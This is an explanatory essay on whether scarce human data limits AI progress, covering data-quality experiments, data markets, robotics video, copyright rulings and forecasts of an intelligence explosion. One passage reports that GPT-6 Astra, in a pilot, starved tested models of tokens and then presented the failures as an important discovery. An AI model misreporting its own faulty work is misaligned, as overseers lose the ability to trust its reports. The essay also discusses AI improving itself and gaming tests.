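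The later models also have many more total parameters and were trained on better text, with more reinforcement learning. Some developers may also have used distillation from stronger models. And if open-weight developers do train for the benchmarks, part of the 18-point gain does not reflect greater capability. Even so, a gain this large is hard to reconcile with the view that capability depends mainly on the number of tokens.

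Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Its *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored higher, at 150 compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Pretraining still matters, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the newer model to advances in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning and alignment.

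### Better text or better models

Developers can also improve their training text without adding more of it. In the June 2026 essay on AI's "black hole" of data, Patel argued that models may not have become much better at learning from each example, and that developers had mostly broadened and improved their training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by Patel and Jerry Han, tested part of this idea.

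For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The earliest recipe is for OpenAI's GPT-2, and the latest is for OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2. The first collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, which consists of pages that a trained classifier picked from a much larger crawl as likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then trained small models from scratch on combinations of these recipes and collections, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP of compute.

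Loss isn't useful for comparing models trained on different texts, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They expressed each improvement as a reduction in compute. If a model trained on newer text reaches the same score with a twelfth of the compute, the newer text counts as a 12-fold improvement.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving over six years | Saving per year |
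|---|---|---|
| Better text | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The 15 in the last row is the annual figure of 1.57 compounded over six years. If the improvements in text and recipe were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44. The lower joint saving suggests that they overlap a good deal, although noisy tests may account for some of the gap. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because separate effects for text and recipe explain 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But that result comes from a smaller budget, with one training run for each combination, and it concerns scores rather than compute.

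Better text contributed more than the better recipe, even after accounting for the overlap between them. For a developer who already has the 2025 recipe, the new text adds a factor of about 4 (15 divided by 3.7). For one who already has the 2025 text, the new recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25.

This is much less certain for large models. The experiment's largest compute budget, 10^19 FLOP, was 50 million times smaller than the estimated training compute for Grok 4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText contains. No model in the experiment ran short of text, so the experiment measured almost entirely the effect of data quality.

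Patel and Han themselves suspect that data quality matters less for frontier models. A small model has limited capacity, so poor pages harm it more, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves fewer pages, so a large model would have to train on the same ones dozens of times.

They also think the experiment undervalues better recipes. Many advances in model design made huge training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that tiny runs don't have. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, program code and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES questions are about ordinary English prose. A programming test might have ranked The Pile higher.

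### How much of software progress is data

Economists of AI use "software progress" for any improvement that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated it by adding time to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/(N^α · e^(gt)) + B/(D^β · e^(ht))

The variable t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h measure how fast the size and data terms shrink when N and D stay the same. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a later figure of threefold a year, which explicitly covers both training techniques and better data. Neither figure includes gains from the later stages of training.

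Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold is far lower. They attribute the difference to their small models, their easy tests and the improvements they left out, such as better ways of splitting text into tokens.

Estimates like Ho's can't separate better text from better technique, because either one improves results at the same N and D. A 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues tried to add up the effects of known changes to models and training, and accounted for a 6,930-fold saving out of the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had found over 11 years. That leaves a factor of about three for better text and everything else, which is close to the opposite of Patel and Han's result. The two may be measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues looked at loss on ordinary text, while developers filter web pages largely to make models better at answering questions, and a model can improve at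 that without predicting a typical web page any better.

The split matters because a shortage of data would slow software progress as well as limit the size of datasets. If Patel and Han's proportions held at the frontier and software progress were threefold a year, better text would contribute a factor of about 2.05 and better recipes a factor of 1.46. If text then stopped improving, software progress would fall to 1.46-fold a year, and compute requirements would take 22 months to halve instead of about 8.

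Growth in compute would partly offset a lack of better text. Effective compute currently grows about 15-fold a year, including a fivefold increase in compute itself. Without better text, it would grow 7.3-fold a year, so each tenfold increase would take about 14 months instead of 10. That is a substantial delay, but far from a stop. The estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han say produced many of the gains of the past two years.

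Gains from filtering may eventually run out, because most of the collections in the study are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and a developer who has already found the best pages can gain little by searching again. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that much of this work consists of training models on different texts and comparing the scores. AI systems could do that themselves, so they might speed up the search well before it is exhausted.

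### Strong where answers can be checked

An overall index can rise while some skills lag. If a lack of data holds models back, they should be weakest at work that leaves few public records or that programs can't grade.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on the security test ExploitBench. Models did less well on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have been sent back or rejected if a human employee had submitted it.

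The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information. But it made basic charts well enough that Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it.

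Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) is more impressed and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But Mollick also found areas where it falls well behind people, and adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

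These scores can't be compared directly, because solving 98 per cent of a set of problems is different from meeting 65 per cent of a list of requirements. Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its method rescales each field to match the general index. The indices can therefore show whether one model is better than another in a field, but not whether AI is better at mathematics than at law.

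Plentiful data does not guarantee that a model will excel in a field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in eleven fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Public code is abundant and programs can test it, so such differences must come from developers' choices about which skills to train.

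The ability to plan research is a more informative case. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. A lack of data may be one reason, because researchers seldom write down why they dropped one idea and pursued another. But thousands of reviews of finished machine-learning papers are public, so models have been trained on plenty of expert criticism.

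Code and mathematics have both plentiful text and reliable checks, so success there can't show which matters more. Tasks with only one of the two offer some evidence. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 were new to the models, but a program can score every move, and the best models now get nearly perfect scores. Well-designed charts are common on the web, but no program can reliably tell a clear one from a cluttered one, and Fable 5.1 did badly even when given examples. These few cases suggest that reliable checks have lately helped more than plentiful examples.

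### What the record leaves open

Two years of faster progress are enough to reject the idea that AI would stall as soon as text grew more slowly than compute. They don't show how fast models would have improved with ten times as much good text. Spending, compute and reinforcement learning all grew during the same period, and any of them could have masked a slowdown caused by scarce data.

The period was also a mild test of data constraints. According to figures from Villalobos and colleagues, demand for distinct usable text overtook the supply only in the second half of 2026, after most of the models on the index had finished training. The rise of 14 points a year therefore mainly reflects progress while text was becoming scarce, and the models that follow Fable 5.2 will be a harder test.

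Even those models' results may be hard to interpret. If they stay on trend, their developers may have learned to do without new human data or found more of it outside the public web. The companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell which.

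## Collecting data that is private or was never recorded

Developers can also look for human data outside the public web. Some of it is in company files, and some will exist only if somebody pays to record it. Money can solve the shortage only if the owners agree to sell and the law allows it.

Will Depue's July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data* describes the internet as a one-time subsidy to AI. For decades people put books, code and discussions online for their own reasons, and AI developers later collected them almost for free. Depue thinks the biggest gap in the data is now tacit knowledge, which people use but have never written down, such as how an insurance clerk senses that a claim needs a second look. Depue argues that with equally good data, models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at software engineering. Nobody can test this until someone collects the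 data. Software also has an advantage besides data, because programs can check the results.

### What developers spend

Depue puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects developers' total spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. He gives no source for the $7 billion, but reports about individual suppliers make it plausible. The main evidence concerns Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write training tasks and grade models' answers. Depue mentions a rumour that its revenue is $2 billion. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from AI model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The $2 billion is June's revenue multiplied by twelve.

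Chinese developers also buy data from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers.

Growing from $7 billion to $100 billion is a 14-fold increase, or almost a doubling every year for four years. Elsewhere the essay predicts only "more than tenfold" growth, which would mean $70 billion. Mercor told investors that its annualised revenue would rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by December, also close to doubling each year. But Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so its growth is a poor guide to how fast their spending will grow. Investors are still optimistic, and in November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence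 for the entire economy*).

These sums are small next to spending on compute. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project, with a plan to spend $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year for one project, about 18 times Depue's figure for all outside data suppliers.

Depue expects the gap to narrow because data and compute matter equally. The Chinchilla law doesn't imply equal spending, though. Let K be the compute bill and W the bill for new text. A model that is 1 per cent larger adds 1 per cent to K and lowers the size term by about α per cent. Buying 1 per cent more text adds 1 per cent to both bills, because the model must also process it, and lowers the data term by about β per cent. A developer gets the most from its money when an extra dollar does equal good either way:

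α · (size term) / K = β · (data term) / (K + W)

W/K = β · (data term) / (α · (size term)) − 1

With the corrected constants, spending on data and compute should be equal only when the data term is about 1.9 times the size term. The right share to spend on data therefore depends on how scarce and expensive text is. The formula also covers only the quantity of text, while developers mostly pay suppliers for kinds of data they lack.

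### Why bulk text is a poor purchase

Villalobos and colleagues worked out what it would take to enlarge the stock of text by hiring writers. Ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce:

40 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 10 million ≈ 70 trillion words a year

The wages are estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars. The word count assumes that nobody takes a day off, and with 250 working days a year it falls to 48 trillion.

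Even all 70 trillion words (88 trillion tokens) would not quite double the 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text on the web. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the extra text would postpone a shortage by about nine months. It would lower the data term in the Chinchilla loss formula, with corrected constants, from 0.016 to 0.013.

Paying people to write new training text would cost far more than the compute to train on it. A writer paid $10 an hour produces about 3,000 tokens in that hour, so the 41 trillion tokens that suit a training run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $137 billion. At roughly the going rate of 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the compute for that run costs about $500 million. No developer would pay hundreds of times the compute bill for text that is, at best, as good as what the web already provides.

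### Why expert data can be a good one

Expert data costs much more per word. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering attorneys that rate. In China, 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in an app, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a recording of a complete work task. A friend at DeepSeek told the founder of one profitable app company that selling the app's data would be a better business.

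Such prices can make sense when the data teaches a model a skill it lacks. Suppose a model can do everything in a bookkeeper's job except match the accounts to the bank's records. Ten thousand recordings of people doing this would cost $15 million. If the trained model saved 100,000 bookkeepers an hour a week each, at $25 an hour, the savings would be $130 million a year. The same $15 million spent on ordinary writing would add less than 0.005 per cent to the stock of web text.

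Depue adds that the last missing skills may be worth the most. A model that can do 99 per cent of a job still needs a person to work with it, so a dataset that supplies the final 1 per cent can be worth a price that would have seemed unreasonable earlier.

All this depends on whether models learn the skill from the recordings. According to 硅星人Pro, buyers have begun to test that by training with and without a supplier's data, and have blacklisted some suppliers whose data was messy. Even well-known material can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding serious problems in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks it checked.

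Many gaps in the data remain. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public AI benchmarks with the US government's list of job tasks and finds that they cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks. Coverage is much better in computing than in healthcare. The map counts tests, not training data, and Mercor profits from the impression that much remains to be done, but probably few developers have trained models for a skill that nobody tests.

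### Recording people at work

Forethought argues that developers could fill these gaps quickly if people cooperated. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the result would be:

1,000 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 330 years of experience

At 40 hours a week, that is about 690,000 hours. Mercor's map lists 923 occupations, so covering them all would take roughly 920,000 people and 640 million hours. Paying everyone $30 an hour just for being recorded would cost a developer about $19 billion. That is less than three times Depue's estimate of the present market, so cost alone would not prevent it.

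The estimate assumes that the whole world helps and that AI learns from experience at least as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects AI to become that efficient only after very rapid progress in which AI improves AI software. Current methods need more data. Waymo's cars, for example, have driven for about 7 million hours, ten times what the 1,000 people would record, and driving is only one skill. Forethought also accepts that some knowledge is specific to a single role, and that the AI would have to shadow the one person who has it, as an apprentice does.

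Recording a thousand accountants from May to August would collect about 330 years of experience, but no complete example of a task that takes longer than four months. It would also miss the closing of the books for the year. The recordings would show what each person chose to do, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### Can practice be hurried?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a broader case against fast learning. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that real practice requires slow and expensive work in the world, so an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at tests while only seeming to get better at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

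Most text about a job describes it without recording how anyone does it. Programming is unusual because the code is itself the work, and the web holds huge amounts of it. No such archive exists for closing an investment deal or negotiating with a militia. Reed compares training on descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. On this view, better sample efficiency can't help because even a very efficient learner needs some data.

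Workplace recordings would supply some of the missing data. Reed concedes in a footnote that a developer could build factories and have the workers wear cameras, but expects this to be slow and very expensive. The expense, however, depends on how efficiently models learn, which Reed discounts. The essay guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. That is more than 10,000 times the 690,000 hours in Forethought's estimate for one job. A more efficient learner would still need data, but collecting enough of it could become cheap rather than unaffordable.

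Reed's argument is stronger for information that does not exist until somebody acts. Recordings of today's shops cannot show how customers will respond to a product nobody has sold, and a simulation would have to guess their preferences. Reed credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the idea that markets bring out preferences no planner could know beforehand.

How much this slows AI depends on how long the feedback takes. Ten thousand copies of a model could each try a different sales pitch and have the results within a week, but they would need much longer to learn whether a five-year contract was a good idea.

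Reed also doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could recognise a good learning method without real problems to try it on. Forethought replies that learning methods transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. Developers could therefore refine a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games have risen rapidly, which gives Forethought's view some support, although tasks such as negotiation have no comparable move-by-move score.

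### Robots and human video

Robotics is a good test of whether developers can overcome a shortage of recorded experience, because it never had a source of data equivalent to the web. *HumanScale* (2026) estimates that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours. At 16 waking hours a day, that is less than three and a half years of one person's life. To collect more, a developer usually has to buy robots and pay people to operate them, so doubling the data roughly doubles the cost.

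Video of people is far more plentiful. *HumanScale* describes HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of human activity, most of it filmed from the person's own viewpoint. But a video of someone folding a towel doesn't contain the commands that would make a robot fold one, and a robot's hand differs from a human's in shape and strength.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes how developers convert such video. Software first estimates the position of the person's hand in three dimensions, then works out how a robot's wrist and fingers could follow the same path without exceeding their joint limits or hitting anything. It also replaces the human hand in the picture with the robot's. A physics simulation corrects movements that look right but the robot could not carry out. Finally, the developer trains the robot on the converted video together with real robot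 data.

*EgoEngine* (2026) presents one system of this kind, which taught robots to handle objects without any demonstrations on a real robot. The survey reports what happened when the researchers left parts of it out:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unconverted human video | 3% |
| Human video with robot movements added | 43% |
| Full conversion, including the robot's appearance | 51% |

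Most of the gain came from working out the movements. Even so, the full system failed about half the time.

*Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a larger project by other developers, which turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data in a robot's format. The extra hours vary existing material, as rewritten text does, so they show the same actions in more settings but add no new tasks.

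Human video also works best alongside robot data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, while training on three hours of robot data alone scored 74. People completed about 1,400 demonstrations an hour, while the robot completed 135. Another study it cites found that results got worse when the share of human data was too high, as can also happen with machine-written text.

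A lot of video is also hard to use in full. *Ego4WAM* (2026) had about 12,000 hours from which software could reliably recover hand movements, and roughly 120,000 hours that were usable only as video. Better hand-tracking software could therefore add more training data than another year of filming.

Engineering has reduced the cost of collecting robot data, but cost is still a barrier. Nobody has yet collected enough to find out whether quantity alone would solve the problem.

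### When every data point is an experiment

Laboratory science offers fewer shortcuts. Biologists can read genetic sequences cheaply, and Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of genetic data a year by 2025. But a sequence doesn't show what a cell will do when a drug blocks one of its proteins, so somebody has to treat the cells and measure the result.

There are too many possible experiments to run them all. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so there are 200 million ways to switch off two at once and 1.3 trillion ways to switch off three. Each result may also differ between a liver cell and a nerve cell. A commenter on Depue's essay points out that simulation is little help here, because people can't simulate a system they don't yet understand.

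A model can still learn a great deal from few measurements if the field has strong regularities. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures, which laboratories had taken five decades to measure. It also used the abundant sequences of related proteins. Nobody knows how many fields are like this. In fields that are not, progress depends on how fast laboratories can work, and AI can help mainly by choosing more informative experiments or running them automatically. Even automated experiments sometimes have to wait for cells to grow.

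### Copyright

Most of the text that developers want already exists and belongs to someone. In the United States, developers' main legal defence for copying it is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

In 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had not broken the law by training on copyrighted books, but that it had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled, and Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Under that ruling, a developer can avoid the problem by buying and scanning a copy of each book.

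In a different case, the developer, Ross Intelligence, lost. It had trained a search engine for lawyers on legal summaries from Thomson Reuters, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had wanted to compete directly with the company whose material it copied. This is the first ruling on AI training by a US appeals court (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Ross's product did not generate text, but lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning on systems that do (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case.

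Judge Sidney Stein in New York is considering the larger question in the combined lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked for a decision without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties in November.

Some of those briefs differ on whether developers could pay for what they use. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors and publishers, replies that robust markets for training licences already exist. The total cost would depend heavily on the price per work, since the 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text are equivalent to 800 million novels of 100,000 words each.

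| Price per 100,000 words | Cost of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| $3,000, as in the Anthropic settlement | $2.4 trillion |
| $100 | $80 billion |
| $10 | $8 billion |

The settlement price compensates for piracy, so an ordinary licence would probably cost much less. At $10 per licence, the whole stock would cost about as much as developers already pay data suppliers each year. But a developer would also have to find and negotiate with millions of owners, many of whom wrote a few forum posts years ago. Both briefs could be right, because licensing is workable with a publisher that has 50,000 books but not for most of the web.

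A ruling against OpenAI would shrink the stock of text available to any developer that obeyed it. Losing half the stock would bring a shortage forward by about nine months if demand grows 2.4-fold a year. The loss of quality might matter more, because books and newspapers are among the best-edited text.

### Websites that set conditions

Website owners can also refuse access. They can use a published file to ask automated collection programs, known as crawlers, to stay away, although a crawler can ignore it. Newer tools can block crawlers outright. Lorica describes how owners can now treat crawlers differently depending on whether they collect pages for search, for training or for an AI agent. One system, still in a closed trial, responds to a crawler's request with a price. An academic publisher has also separated uses, letting AI products look things up in some of its books but not allowing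 training on them.

Blocking works better for new pages than for old ones, which developers and public archives may have copied years ago, so it should hurt most where a model needs current information. If sites charge for access instead of refusing it, developers with large budgets will often be able to pay, but smaller developers and universities may not.

### Companies that won't share

Companies own the most valuable work records and usually refuse to share them because they fear that AI developers will train models on the records and sell the same expertise to competitors.

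Forethought thinks a high enough price can persuade reluctant firms to sell their private data. Suppose a firm expects its methods to earn it $50 million over the next decade. If an AI trained on them could create $500 million of value across the industry, the developer could offer the firm $100 million, perhaps in shares, and both would gain. A firm with unique records can hold out for most of the gain, but if ten insurers have similar records, the developer needs data from only one or two, and each has a reason to sell before the others do.

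Forethought is more confident about exclusive deals, in which the developer trains a model on one company's data and only that company can use it. The company keeps its advantage and benefits from automation. But the developer may have to train the same skill separately for each customer, which wastes data if the customers do mostly similar work. A commenter on Depue's essay favours this arrangement and thinks it would push developers to make models that learn more efficiently on the job.

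Privacy technology may help with some refusals to share data. In what Depue calls confidential training, a sealed computer could decrypt a hospital's records, train the model on them and release only the model, so the developer's staff would never see a patient's file. But a model can memorise parts of its training data, so the developer would also need to limit how much any one record can influence it. Such limits protect individuals well but tend to make it harder for the model to learn from rare cases, which may be what the developer wanted. They also don't help a company that mainly worries about competition, because the purpose of training is to teach the model the company's general methods.

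Data owners also have practical reasons for distrust. 硅星人Pro reports that Mercor suffered a 4-terabyte data leak and faces a class-action lawsuit, and that Meta suspended work with the company. Forethought adds that employees may resist recording work that an AI will take over. It expects these obstacles to weaken in competitive industries, because firms will find it hard to hold back once a rival has automated.

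### China's national datasets

A government can try to solve the permission problem directly. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build high-quality datasets for important industries by the end of 2028. The datasets must have been shown to work in practice, according to 第一财经's *国家数据局：到2028年底 建成一批覆盖重点领域* (2026). *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) lists manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, farming, self-driving cars and robots among the fields the plan covers.

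Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that the datasets totalled 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up more than 60 per cent in three months, and that seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data. At 4 bytes a token, that much text would be more than 700 times the size of the indexed web, so most of the data must be images, video and readings from machines. The volume is a poor guide to how useful the data is, because large video files, such as factory footage of an empty floor, can contain little useful information.

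The state's influence over data owners also has limits. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest apps, do not share their data with outside developers, and that Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training. Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American suppliers, which suggests that they can't yet get everything they need at home.

The plan could still provide unusually good evidence about how much permission to use data matters. Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals and use similar methods. If their models become better than American ones at running factories or power grids after 2028, the most likely reason will be access to data.

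## How the answer changes forecasts of a stall or of very capable AI

Results from China's datasets won't arrive until after 2028, but forecasters have to judge sooner how much a data shortage matters. A shortage could contribute to three different outcomes. In a stall, the best models level off for several years, still well below human experts in most fields. In steady progress, AI masters one field after another as developers collect data on each, so it might match accountants in 2029 and electricians in 2037. In rapid general progress, AI overtakes human experts in nearly every field within a year or two.

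### A tree with invented numbers

The odds of a stall or of very capable AI depend on whether data is scarce enough to stop progress, whether substitutes arrive in time, and whether AI can take over AI research before it can take over most other work. A probability tree shows how these combine, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a shortage of human data would stop progress unless someone found a way around it. Suppose also that, if such a shortage occurs, there is a 70 per cent chance that substitutes such as synthetic data, practice on checkable tasks or more efficient learning arrive in time. The chance of a shortage with no substitute is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. In the other 79 per cent of cases, developers have enough data.

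Suppose that with enough data, there is a 40 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research first and rapid general progress follows. Otherwise progress is steady. Without enough data, it would be harder to train an AI researcher, so suppose the chance falls to 10 per cent. In that 10 per cent of cases, the AI researchers find a substitute for the missing data. Otherwise progress stalls.

Rapid: 0.79 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 34%

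Steady: 0.79 × 0.6 ≈ 47%

Stall: 0.21 × 0.9 ≈ 19%

The table moves one input at a time by 20 percentage points. Because of rounding, some rows add up to 101.

| Input changed | Stall | Steady | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 47% | 34% |
| Data binds: 50% | 14% | 51% | 36% |
| Data binds: 90% | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| Substitutes arrive: 50% | 32% | 39% | 30% |
| Substitutes arrive: 90% | 6% | 56% | 38% |
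| AI research automated first: 20% | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| AI research automated first: 60% | 18% | 32% | 51% |

The chance of a stall depends mostly on substitutes for data, and the chance of rapid progress depends mostly on automating AI research. Whether data limits progress matters less, changing the probability of any outcome by at most 11 percentage points. Even knowing for certain that public text would run out in 2028 would therefore help little in predicting the outcome.

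The tree is too simple because a lack of data about how researchers work could itself prevent AI from taking over their jobs. If that cut the chance of automation from 40 to 20 per cent, the chance of rapid progress would also halve. Data scarcity would then matter a great deal, even if there were plenty of ordinary text.

### What forecasters assume about data

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI scaling would stagnate for lack of data, according to Villalobos and colleagues. If the tree's other inputs stay the same, that estimate implies about 84 per cent confidence that substitutes for data will work. Amodei made it before the first reasoning models, so it is mainly of historical interest.

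Newer forecasts are mostly about how soon AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its views in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model.

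Most of the group's methods extend recent trends in research speed and automation. These trends reflect the data supply only indirectly, through whatever data developers managed to get. Extending them assumes that good data will stay about as easy to find, and could miss a shortage that has not yet slowed progress.

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

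Data from inside AI companies gives another reason for doubt. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of tasks AI can complete at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. If task length grows sevenfold a year, a 33-fold gap equals about 1.8 years of progress. A shortage of data on messy real work could cause such a gap, but so could other weaknesses.

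Patel changed position in the same month. The June essay on AI's "black hole" of data had argued that models need many expert demonstrations of every skill. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed partly because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because a developer can test whether a new method works without a deep theory of why.

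Patel still thinks data explains much of AI's progress, but now expects AI to be able to improve the data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel points out that public training text improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data. This work takes machine learning skill but no expertise in law or medicine.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied to Patel that somebody first has to define good performance, which also requires data and environments. Patel suggested measures that don't depend on any one field, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly an AI masters a new video game. These would help researchers find better learning methods, but they wouldn't show whether an AI gives good legal advice. The evidence about filtering also doesn't show that AI could replace expert demonstrations in fields like law.

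In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI will rapidly improve itself with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent and expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away" as research speeds up. They thus disagree mainly about whether automated researchers could solve the data problem, not about how much text is left.

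Economic models don't settle this either. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour, and found that it did in 49 per cent of runs. Acceleration required AI both to automate more research tasks and to do more research per unit of compute. Efficiency was improving at close to the minimum rate required, and uncertainty about that rate mattered more than all other uncertainties combined.

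A lack of compute could also prevent rapid progress, even with plenty of data, so slow progress would not prove that data was the constraint. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that extra research labour can make up for limited compute in one model, but not in another that focuses on experiments at the largest scale.

### Forethought's argument, phase by phase

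In his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson considers how a data shortage might affect a software intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves AI software while hardware grows slowly. He covers the periods before, during and after the explosion.

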